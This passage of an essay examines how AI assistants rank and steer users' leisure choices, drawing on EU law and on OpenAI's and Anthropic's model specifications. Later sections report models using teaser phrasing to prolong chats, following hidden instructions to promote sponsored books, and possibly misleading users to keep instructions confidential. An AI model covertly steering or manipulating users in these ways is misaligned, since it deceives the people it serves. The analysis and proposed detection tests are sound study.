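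Leaving is easy only if Dana notices a reason to leave. She will notice if the assistant nags her about the cello, but if it never mentions the pottery class, she will see nothing to complain about. She may also have spent months telling it what she likes, and she would have to start again elsewhere. Habit also favours the assistant people already use, since, as Vermeulen and Lemoine mention, they can make ChatGPT's search function their browser's default. Dana can vote against her councillors without leaving town, but users of an assistant do not elect its designers, so a designer who puts music first is self-appointed, like Kramer's busybody.

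Switching assistants also does Dana little good if they are all alike. Suppose she consults three, each of which leaves out the pottery class half the time. If their omissions are independent, all three will leave it out only one time in eight, but if they always leave out the same things, she won't hear about the class half the time, however many she consults.

The models in the mock shop and in the test of stored user profiles differed mostly in the errors they made. Models could make different mistakes and still all favor yoga and museums. *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024), on how computing has changed social relations, describes an industry that could produce such similarity, in which a few companies develop the most capable models and other businesses adapt them. The music school's app and the gym's app could then have the same preferences because they are built on the same model, even though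 they look like rivals.

### What one ranking does to a continent

People who worry about scale can accept that any one person is free to leave, because their concern is the surroundings in which everyone learns what there is to do. In a passage that Townshend quotes in *Ronald Dworkin on democracy*, Dworkin says each person should choose ethical values for himself "rather than yield to the coercive choices of others". A ranked list coerces nobody, so Dana has no complaint on that principle alone. But Dworkin also wanted the culture to grow out of millions of separate decisions, and a single company ranking activities for millions of people fits poorly with that aim.

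Some arithmetic helps to show how much one ranking could do. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- 1 per cent of them ask each month how to spend a free evening, which is 1.59 million people;
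- the designer puts music first for all of them;
- the EU has 450 million people, and Dana's town, with 45,000, has its proportionate share of users.

The remaining assumption is what share of those who ask try music because of the ranking. The middle row uses 1.4 percentage points, the average effect of a nudge in the American government trials.

| Extra share who try music | People a month in the EU | People a month in Dana's town |
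|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 3,182 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 points | 22,274 | 2.2 |
| 5 points | 79,550 | 8.0 |

These figures leave out people who ask ChatGPT without using its search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that search users are only part of its European audience. Even so, the middle row is less alarming in the last column than in the one before it. Two more beginners at the music school do not amount to a new culture, and a popular television series about a cellist might have a larger effect, even though a decision that moves 22,000 people a month sounds very powerful.

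The more worrying feature is that everyone moves in the same direction. Suppose that 10,000 councils together moved the same 22,274 people, but each council chose its favourite from ten good activities roughly at random. Each activity would gain about 2,200 people across the EU. If one designer chose music for everyone, music would gain all 22,274. If different people responded each month and kept playing, Dana's town would have about 27 new musicians after a year. If many of them came from the pottery class, the class might close, as it might after a subsidy for the cello. But the same would happen in other towns, so pottery classes would be harder to find anywhere nearby.

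### Lazar on algorithmic power

A defender of the developer could reply that guidebooks and newspapers have always influenced large numbers of people, and nobody asks them to behave like governments. Lazar's work suggests a relevant difference. He uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for the computer systems through which people now connect with one another, and he includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among them. Unlike older intermediaries, these systems can monitor the relations they mediate and intervene as things happen. An assistant can detect that Dana ignored the cello on Tuesday and try a different description on Wednesday, whereas a guidebook stays the same when she skips the chapter on concerts. This is the persistence that made a council's deliberate tax more troubling than an accidental one.

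Lazar thinks people who use this kind of power govern others. He counts nudging as governing, alongside coercion and force, so a developer can govern Dana without threatening her. He holds that the use of such power can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and is carried out by someone with the authority to do so.

This is useful because it separates questions that perfectionists can easily confuse. If the designer is right that music is better than the game, that shows at most that his goal is good. Dana can still ask whether he announced the policy, whether anybody can challenge it, and what gave him the right to decide.

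The designer might say that Dana gave him the authority when she installed the assistant, which is fair if she knew what she was installing. But the assistant is an intermediary, so it also affects people who never agreed to anything, such as the pottery teacher, who loses pupils when it leaves out her class. News publishers are in a similar position. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is investigating whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

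Requiring the teacher's consent would be too much. A guidebook can ruin a restaurant by omitting it, and its writers don't need the owner's permission. The teacher's complaint becomes serious when most potential pupils find classes through one assistant, because she then has no other good way to reach them. Lazar thinks AI agents might eventually become universal intermediaries between people and all their digital technology, so that users wouldn't need to know beforehand that something was possible. He adds that talking to a computer may be awkward, and that security problems may limit how far people can rely on such agents. But if he is right, Dana could come to rely on one company to learn what there is to want. That company would have much of the responsibility of a public institution, even though it couldn't use force as a state can.

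For now, the developer seems to be somewhere between Dana's friend and her council. It may openly favour music, since people who disagree can ignore it or leave. Because of its size, it has a stronger duty than a friend to say what it is doing and to avoid hiding the same things from everybody.

### Four remedies

One remedy is for the developer to refuse to rank activities by its own view of the good life, even though it cannot be neutral in its effects. This neutrality suits Dana when she asks what is on tonight, but not when she says she is tired of the game and asks for a better way to spend her evenings, because she then wants a judgement. Neutrality therefore works best as a default that users can set aside. The assistant also needs another sensible way to rank activities. Ranking by popularity would avoid relying on a view of the good life, but it would reward whichever company is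 best at keeping people at their screens.

Users could instead choose the values that the ranking follows. This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues want from "agent advocates", agents under the user's control. Letting users choose is the best answer to the question of authority, since the designer needs no right to decide for Dana if she decides for herself. But many people never change a setting. If 90 per cent of users kept a default that put music first, the figure of 22,274 would fall only to about 20,000. The developer would do better to ask people which values they want when they start, as the council could ask about lessons on a form.

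Even then, Dana cannot ask for an activity she has never heard of. The assistant could choose one of its five suggestions at random. If the town has 40 activities and the other four suggestions stay the same, the random one could be any of the remaining 36. Over 30 evenings, Dana would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing the pottery class at least once, since 1 − (35/36)³⁰ ≈ 0.57. One suggestion each evening would be less relevant to her, which seems a minor drawback.

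Users can leave an assistant more easily when there are more providers, and competition law can help newcomers. A July 2026 decision requires Google to share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access. But competition is a limited protection for how people spend their evenings. Rivals may compete to make assistants that are useful or ones that are hard to stop using, and users who give in to temptation may reward the providers of the latter. Competition also doesn't correct omissions that all the rivals share.

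The last remedy is public justification. Hardly any ranking could meet Gaus's strict version of it, which even a subsidised swimming pool would probably fail. A more modest version would require the developer to publish its reasons, hear complaints from people like the pottery teacher, and answer them. This would greatly improve the procedure, but it would not by itself give the developer authority, since explaining a decision clearly doesn't give anyone the right to make it.

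Dana would probably benefit most from choosing her own values and seeing an occasional random suggestion. Public reasons matter more for people outside the conversation, because her settings do not protect them.

### What EU law restricts

The EU has rules on both manipulation and ranking, but they cover less of this steering than one might expect. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, to distort people's behaviour. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the distortion must be material and result from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban can apply even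 if nobody intended to manipulate, which makes it similar to theories on which manipulators may simply be careless.

Suppose the assistant falsely tells Dana that it ranked the list by her preferences. This deception might well impair her decision. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the Article 5 ban, and an evening at a cello lesson is not a significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, but on this reading the ban does not cover the case that most troubles philosophers, in which someone deceives a person for her own good and she benefits. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. An assistant that openly said its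 makers favoured music would be unlikely to breach the ban.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act looks more promising. As reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it requires providers of online platforms to explain, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options people have to change those parameters. That would seem to cover a policy of putting music first.

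But the disclosure duty probably does not apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online *search engine*, and the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* interprets the duty as not applying to search engines. Article 27's wording supports this reading because it names only platforms. The Act's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, defines a platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. An answer that only Dana sees does not fit that definition.

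The Act is not entirely consistent on this point. Article 38 requires very large platforms and very large search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, "in addition to" what Article 27 requires, which could imply that Article 27 already binds both. By contrast, the definition of a recommender system in Prighter's *General Provisions* mentions only systems that online platforms use. Taken literally, search engines would have no recommender systems, and the reference to them in Article 38 would be pointless. At least one of these provisions has to be read loosely. Freshfields' view still seems more natural, since a duty normally binds those it names, but a court could disagree.

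Even if Article 27 applied, it might not help Dana much. It allows a company to put the disclosure in its terms and conditions, which she is unlikely to read, and Freshfields says companies need not list every parameter or say how much weight each has. A company could say that the ranking reflects "your interests, popularity and editorial judgement" without revealing how often editorial judgement overrides the other two.

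The option without profiling has a different gap, because it would not stop a designer from putting music first for everyone, which requires no profile. Freshfields explains profiling as using personal data to infer something about a person beyond what she has entered. Turning it off should stop the assistant from inferring from Dana's habits that she would rather play the game, while perhaps still letting it use her note about music.

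The wider duties on very large services could matter more. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with them, which includes assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. It is less clear how far the duties extend to conversations without web search, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study such risks, so they might discover omissions that no individual user could notice. A mild preference for the cello is unlikely to count as such a risk, but a design that kept people talking to the assistant late into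 the night might.

These duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises developers of other assistants that search the web to expect designation if they have a large European audience. The EU therefore treats size as a reason for extra scrutiny, but it does not demand neutrality about how to live. The duty to protect well-being could even push a developer away from neutrality. Suppose the Commission pressed OpenAI to rank music above games for the sake of people's mental health. The ranking would no longer be only a private adviser's opinion, and Dana could make all the same objections to the Commission that she made to her council.

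## What published model specifications say about wellbeing and steering

EU law permits much of this steering, so Dana's protection depends partly on what the developer promises. A model specification is a document in which an AI developer states how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both are public, so they help determine what users can fairly expect, and that expectation seemed the best standard for judging most of what Dana's assistant does.

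OpenAI mostly gives instructions and assigns each a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. A user can override a "user-level" default by asking explicitly, and even a hint can override a "guideline". Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it explains the few strict rules it does impose. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

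### From changing minds to having an agenda

OpenAI published a first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the draft's default behaviours. Taken literally, this would have forbidden an assistant to talk Dana into playing the cello. It would also have hindered ordinary help, such as giving a student the best case against her own view before a debate, or correcting a man who is wrong about the dose of a medicine.

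The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wants the assistant to argue for taxes, and treats replying that the user is entitled to his opinion as a violation. But the assistant must not steer people "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

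The old default was about the effect on the user's mind, while the newer rule is about whose purpose the influence serves. This seems a clear improvement. If Dana asks for the best case for taking up the cello again, an assistant that makes it is carrying out her plan, like the friend she asked to nag her. The newer rule also fits Raz's idea of independence, since it rules out subjecting Dana to somebody else's aims but still lets her hear an argument.

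Under OpenAI's specification, the assistant should still usually explain the main views on moral questions without taking a side, although it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects an answer that presents adoption as the better choice. Telling Dana, unprompted, that music is a better pastime than games would probably break the same rule.

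OpenAI has also changed its mind about who should pursue the good of humanity. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first draft, listed "Benefit humanity" among the objectives meant to guide the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) describes this as the company's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

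Neutralists make a similar argument about the state. The argument here is only that OpenAI lacks the authority to decide for everybody which ways of life are better. It allows that some are better than others. That gives an assistant a strong reason not to overrule Dana, but only a weak reason not to mention cello lessons.

OpenAI is not completely neutral. When a request is ambiguous, it tells its models to assume that the user has "a weak preference towards self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth" and the flourishing of humanity. Much of that list would fit an objective-list theory, though OpenAI presents it as a guess about what people want. Any instruction, even an implicit one, overrides the guess, as does evidence that the user has different preferences. Chan could accept most of this, since the goods are widely recognised and nobody has to pursue them.

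But "What should I do tonight?" is ambiguous. If the assistant knows nothing else about Dana, this assumption could lead it to rank the cello above the game without telling her why. A harmless guess would then have much the same effect as the designer's preference for music.

### Pushing back, refusing and taking control

OpenAI is clearer about the more forceful things Dana's assistant might do. Its models should think about how to help users achieve their long-term goals, but should not pursue those goals in ways the user's instructions don't call for. In OpenAI's example, the assistant may advise someone who has fallen out with a colleague but may not message the colleague itself. Similarly, it could suggest cello lessons to Dana but should not enrol her.

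The assistant may also "politely push back" when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. It may not refuse a request unless a rule or instruction requires it to. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first asking the user to justify the company ethically. If the assistant should help with that plan, it should certainly tell Dana when her tournament starts. It could remind her that she had wanted to play more music, but it would still have to give her the time.

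An assistant that withheld Dana's subscription payment would break a root rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. When an assistant acts on someone's behalf, the two must share an understanding of what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must ask. The assistant may not go outside those limits, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. This is stricter than Raz's view that a government may sometimes reduce a person's autonomy now to give her more later. The strictness seems right for an assistant, which may know little about Dana's life and can easily ask her before it acts.

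The rule is less helpful if Dana wants to bind herself. Suppose on Monday she tells the assistant to hold Tuesday's payment until she has practised, whatever she says on the day, and then on Tuesday she changes her mind. OpenAI says a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so by default the assistant should probably pay. But one could argue that Monday's instruction was about how to treat Tuesday's, so following its spirit means refusing. OpenAI's rules do not clearly settle which instruction the assistant should follow.

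The table shows how the main rules compare with the means open to Dana's council.

| Rule | Its effect on Dana | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with long-term goals (OpenAI) | The assistant can mention cello lessons | Enabling |
| Assume a weak preference for self-actualisation (OpenAI) | It may put the lessons higher when her request is vague | Making attractive, or a nudge |
| Push back politely, then defer (OpenAI) | It can remind her of her plan | Open persuasion |
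| Have no agenda of its own (OpenAI) | It may not hide the tournament to get her playing music | Forbids manipulation |
| Stay within agreed limits (OpenAI) | It may not hold back her payment | Forbids coercion |
| Respect real-world ties (OpenAI) | It will not try to replace her friends | Withholds an option |
| Allow reliance that she would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | It can plan her evenings if she would approve | Enabling, with a limit |

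### A rule that users cannot waive

OpenAI comes closest to protecting an objective good against a user's wishes in its rule about real-world ties, which it added at root level in October 2025. The assistant may not engage in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". If a user says he might stop talking to his friends because they never understand him, the assistant should sympathise but suggest telling them how he feels. It should not agree that people let you down, or invite him to rely on it instead.

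The word "desire" is important. Suppose a man talks to an assistant every evening until he no longer wants human company and is perfectly content without it. On a simple desire theory he has lost nothing, because he has no unsatisfied desire for friends. OpenAI's rule still counts his case as a failure. The most natural explanation is that friendship is good for people even when they no longer want it. But OpenAI could also reply that most people would be horrified to learn in advance that they would end up this way.

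Because this is a root rule, the man cannot waive it, and neither can a company that wants to build a companion app on OpenAI's models. The rule looks paternalistic, but it isn't coercive in any ordinary sense, because OpenAI does not threaten him or stop him from using another company's product. It only declines to supply something, as a bartender might with a regular whose drinking is ruining his marriage. The hermits Mang mentioned have a better complaint. If a man chose solitude long before he used an assistant, the assistant did not undermine his desire for company, so a sensible reading of the rule would not apply it to him.

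OpenAI is more openly paternalistic with teenagers. On 18 December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits OpenAI to putting their safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" and to encouraging offline relationships. Few liberals would object, since most accept more paternalism towards children than towards adults. It is harder to explain why an adult may waive OpenAI's default against flattery but not its rule about companionship. One possible answer, Raz's, is that a person who asks for flattery can stop whenever she likes, whereas a person who no longer wants other people's company may no longer be able to notice that something is wrong.

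### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether she would endorse it on reflection. Suppose Dana lets Claude plan all her evenings. Her reliance is acceptable if she would be glad to save the effort, but not if she would be dismayed to find that she can no longer think of anything to do without its help.

On its face, this test depends on Dana's own values. The result does not depend on whether planning one's own evenings is an objective good, and the test allows two people to rely on Claude to different degrees. It resembles the more careful desire theories, on which what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she thought about her life as a whole.

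But the result of the test depends on what counts as reflection. Dana might think for an hour about the values she has now, or she might imagine having played the cello again for a year. Reichlin expects most people to come to value objective goods once they have tried them, so the longer and better informed the reflection, the closer the result comes to his list of those goods. Claude also has to guess the result, usually without asking, and an assistant trained to have good values may easily assume that anyone who thought hard enough would share them.

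Anthropic's wording allows both interpretations. It wants Claude to treat users as adults capable of "deciding" what is good for them in one place, and of "determining" it in another. On an objective theory, Dana can determine what is good for her by finding out, but she can't make the game good for her by deciding that it is. Anthropic also distinguishes real helpfulness, which reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions", from simply following instructions or pleasing them. A deep interest could be something Dana cares about deeply, or something that is good for her whether or not she cares about it.

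The two readings have different implications when Dana has thought calmly about her evenings and still prefers the game. If endorsement means Dana's own endorsement, Claude should help her enjoy the game, but if it means the endorsement of a wiser Dana who appreciates music properly, Claude might keep bringing up the cello. The first reading seems better because it fits Anthropic's insistence on treating users as intelligent adults and avoids mistaking every unwelcome preference for a failure to reflect.

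Even on that reading, the test has a weakness, because months of conversation with an assistant can change what a person would endorse. If Claude has been planning Dana's evenings for a year, she may approve of the arrangement because she has forgotten what it was like to choose. It would be fairer to ask what she would have said at the start, or what she would say after a few weeks of planning for herself.

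### Rules or judgement

Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules amounts to a criticism of documents like OpenAI's. Anthropic says that situations often arise that rules weren't written for, and that following rules rigidly can do harm. It also worries that training Claude on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when someone discusses their emotions, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

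thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, praises the 2024 draft as "a solid first attempt" and describes the revision of February 2025 as essentially a chain of command in five levels, together with particular rules for safety and performance. He calls the whole scheme deontological, meaning that it works by rules and duties, not by weighing outcomes.

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will not capture everything about a model's behaviour, but argues that even a more intelligent model would need them, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, OpenAI argues, the model would make all those decisions itself, and people would have nothing specific to debate.

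If Dana has ignored every musical suggestion for two months, a rule is unlikely to settle whether she has given up the cello or is giving in to temptation, and an assistant with good judgement would do better. But she can tell whether an assistant held back her payment, while she would find it very hard to show that it had misjudged her deep interests. Rules are therefore more valuable where the assistant has power over her money or accounts, and judgement is more valuable where it only makes suggestions. Anthropic takes a similar view, favouring firm rules where mistakes would be serious enough.

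### Who may rank in silence

None of the rules described so far deals specifically with the order of a list. The closest are OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis and its definition of lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands to be true. That definition clearly covers leaving out the tournament, because Dana asked about her game and would be left believing that nothing was scheduled. It does not clearly cover a list that puts the cello first and the pottery class last, because everything on the list is true and nothing is missing.

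The rule against selective emphasis would cover that list if the assistant were pursuing its own agenda, but often the agenda will be someone else's. OpenAI lets businesses instruct the assistants they build on its models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other shops unprompted and to steer customers back to its own products. OpenAI considers this acceptable, and so would most customers, because they know whose assistant they are talking to.

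Now suppose a cello teacher has paid the owner of a general app for finding things to do, and the owner has told the OpenAI model it runs on to put music first. Dana has no reason to suspect this. OpenAI says its models must not quietly apply an instruction if doing so would mislead the user. For example, if a business tells the assistant to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should say it can't answer in miles. By the same reasoning, the app should tell Dana that it favours music.

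Instructions that the business has explicitly marked as confidential are an exception, however. If Dana asks an app with such an instruction why the cello is at the top, OpenAI would prefer that the assistant refuse to answer, but it would rather the assistant mislead her than reveal the instruction. A refusal might at least make her suspicious, but if she never asks, she will see only the list.

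OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue goals covertly without "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", and it names the business as one such level. This seems to be the most serious gap in its rules, because the app's owner may have agreed to the steering without the consent of Dana, whose evening it changes.

OpenAI argues in its defence that businesses which restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, and that its usage policies separately forbid some kinds of deception. The argument from competition works for restrictions that users notice, but it works badly for an undisclosed ranking, because users will not leave an app over a preference they cannot see.

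OpenAI holds its own product, ChatGPT, to a higher standard. It promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and it does not want other companies' customisation to introduce biases or omissions that make it harder for people to form informed opinions. The same reasons apply to a ranking of hobbies, though it is not quite an opinion.

All of these rules are harder to apply to a bias that nobody intended. The models in the mock shop favoured certain positions on the page without being told to. A model that favours cellos because of its training data is not obviously *attempting* to steer anyone. OpenAI shows some concern for such effects when it says its models should not avoid topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale", could shut viewpoints out of public life. It could quite easily extend this concern to activities, since an assistant that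 never mentions a pottery class to millions of people could shut it out in the same way.

### The promise about revenue, and advertising

OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its model specification on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This root rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or act as an enforcer of morality. In OpenAI's example, a user with little money wonders whether to pay for ChatGPT. He needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, so the assistant should tell him that the free version may be enough.

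In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says the section includes a commitment to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise covers how the company trains its models as well as what they do. OpenAI says such commitments go beyond behaviour that anyone can directly measure. If Dana notices that ChatGPT keeps her talking, she cannot tell whether OpenAI trained it to do so, whether it learned the habit from users who rated chatty answers highly, or whether she is enjoying the conversation.

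On 16 March 2026, nine days before the post, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling users that they'll never believe something. Such phrases give people a reason to send another message without giving them any information. So about six months after OpenAI had forbidden its models to have goals of their own, one of them was using phrasing that suits a company that wants people's time. But OpenAI's correction is what one would hope for from a company that meant what it said.

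The promise does not strictly conflict with the advertising that OpenAI has announced inside ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so an advertisement that appears beside an answer without affecting it would not break the promise. A newspaper can likewise carry car advertisements and still review cars honestly.

Still, advertising changes what the company gains from a conversation. Suppose ChatGPT showed an advertisement after every third reply. An assistant that found Dana a choir in two replies would earn OpenAI nothing, while one that took nine would show her three advertisements. OpenAI could honestly believe that the longer conversation was more helpful, because "non-beneficial" is open to judgement and the company does the judging. Even if the model ranked its own suggestions fairly, people would look first at an advertisement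 for a cello teacher placed above the answer. Dana needs protection from the whole page, but the Model Spec covers only part of it.

OpenAI could make the commitment easier to trust by publishing how it distinguishes beneficial from non-beneficial time, and by letting outsiders compare answers given with and without advertisements. If the suggestions in those answers differed systematically, the advertising would be influencing them.

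### Whether the models comply

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 revision, OpenAI published some early results on how well its models followed the document. It reported progress over time and areas for improvement. In March 2026 it released a larger set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of short scenarios to cover as many of the document's claims as possible. OpenAI concludes that its models' compliance has improved broadly over time, but adds that the comparison slightly favors newer models because it judges older ones by rules that OpenAI wrote later.

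These tests are useful for rules that a model can visibly break in one reply, for example by lecturing a man about tobacco. They are OpenAI's assessment of its own models, although it has released them for others to examine.

Scenarios are less informative about what happens over months. *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of real conversations, describes people who came to treat an assistant as a moral arbiter, possibly without any single reply looking alarming. This pattern conflicts with Anthropic's wish that Claude treat people as capable of judging what is good for them, and probably few of those people would endorse it on reflection.

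The experiment by Salvi and colleagues raises a different problem. Leading models followed hidden instructions to promote sponsored books, which is better evidence of a gap in OpenAI's rules than of disobedience. The rules bar a model from having its own agenda, but under them this agenda belonged to whoever wrote the instructions. A model can therefore obey that rule and still effectively promote somebody else's agenda.

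Silent ranking needs its own test, because it can't be detected from one list. Suppose a town has 40 activities and an assistant suggests five at a time. If it chose at random, the pottery class would appear in one list out of eight on average. If a researcher asked 400 times, in fresh conversations, the class should appear about 50 times, and chance alone would seldom bring that below 37. If it appeared only 20 times, something other than chance would be keeping it off the lists.

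That would still not show that the assistant was steering anyone wrongly, since a good ranking is not random. The researcher would also have to vary what the user wants. If the cello came first for 80 per cent of pretend users who asked for music and 10 per cent of those who asked to get fit, the ranking would reflect the users' aims. If the figures were 80 and 75 per cent, it would reflect someone else's. Shuffling the town's list before each request would show whether the assistant favours cellos or whatever is listed first.

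A test like this would cost little, and a developer could run it before every release. Outsiders could run it too if they had access to the product Dana uses, including its memory and advertisements. Dana could not run it herself because she sees only her own list.
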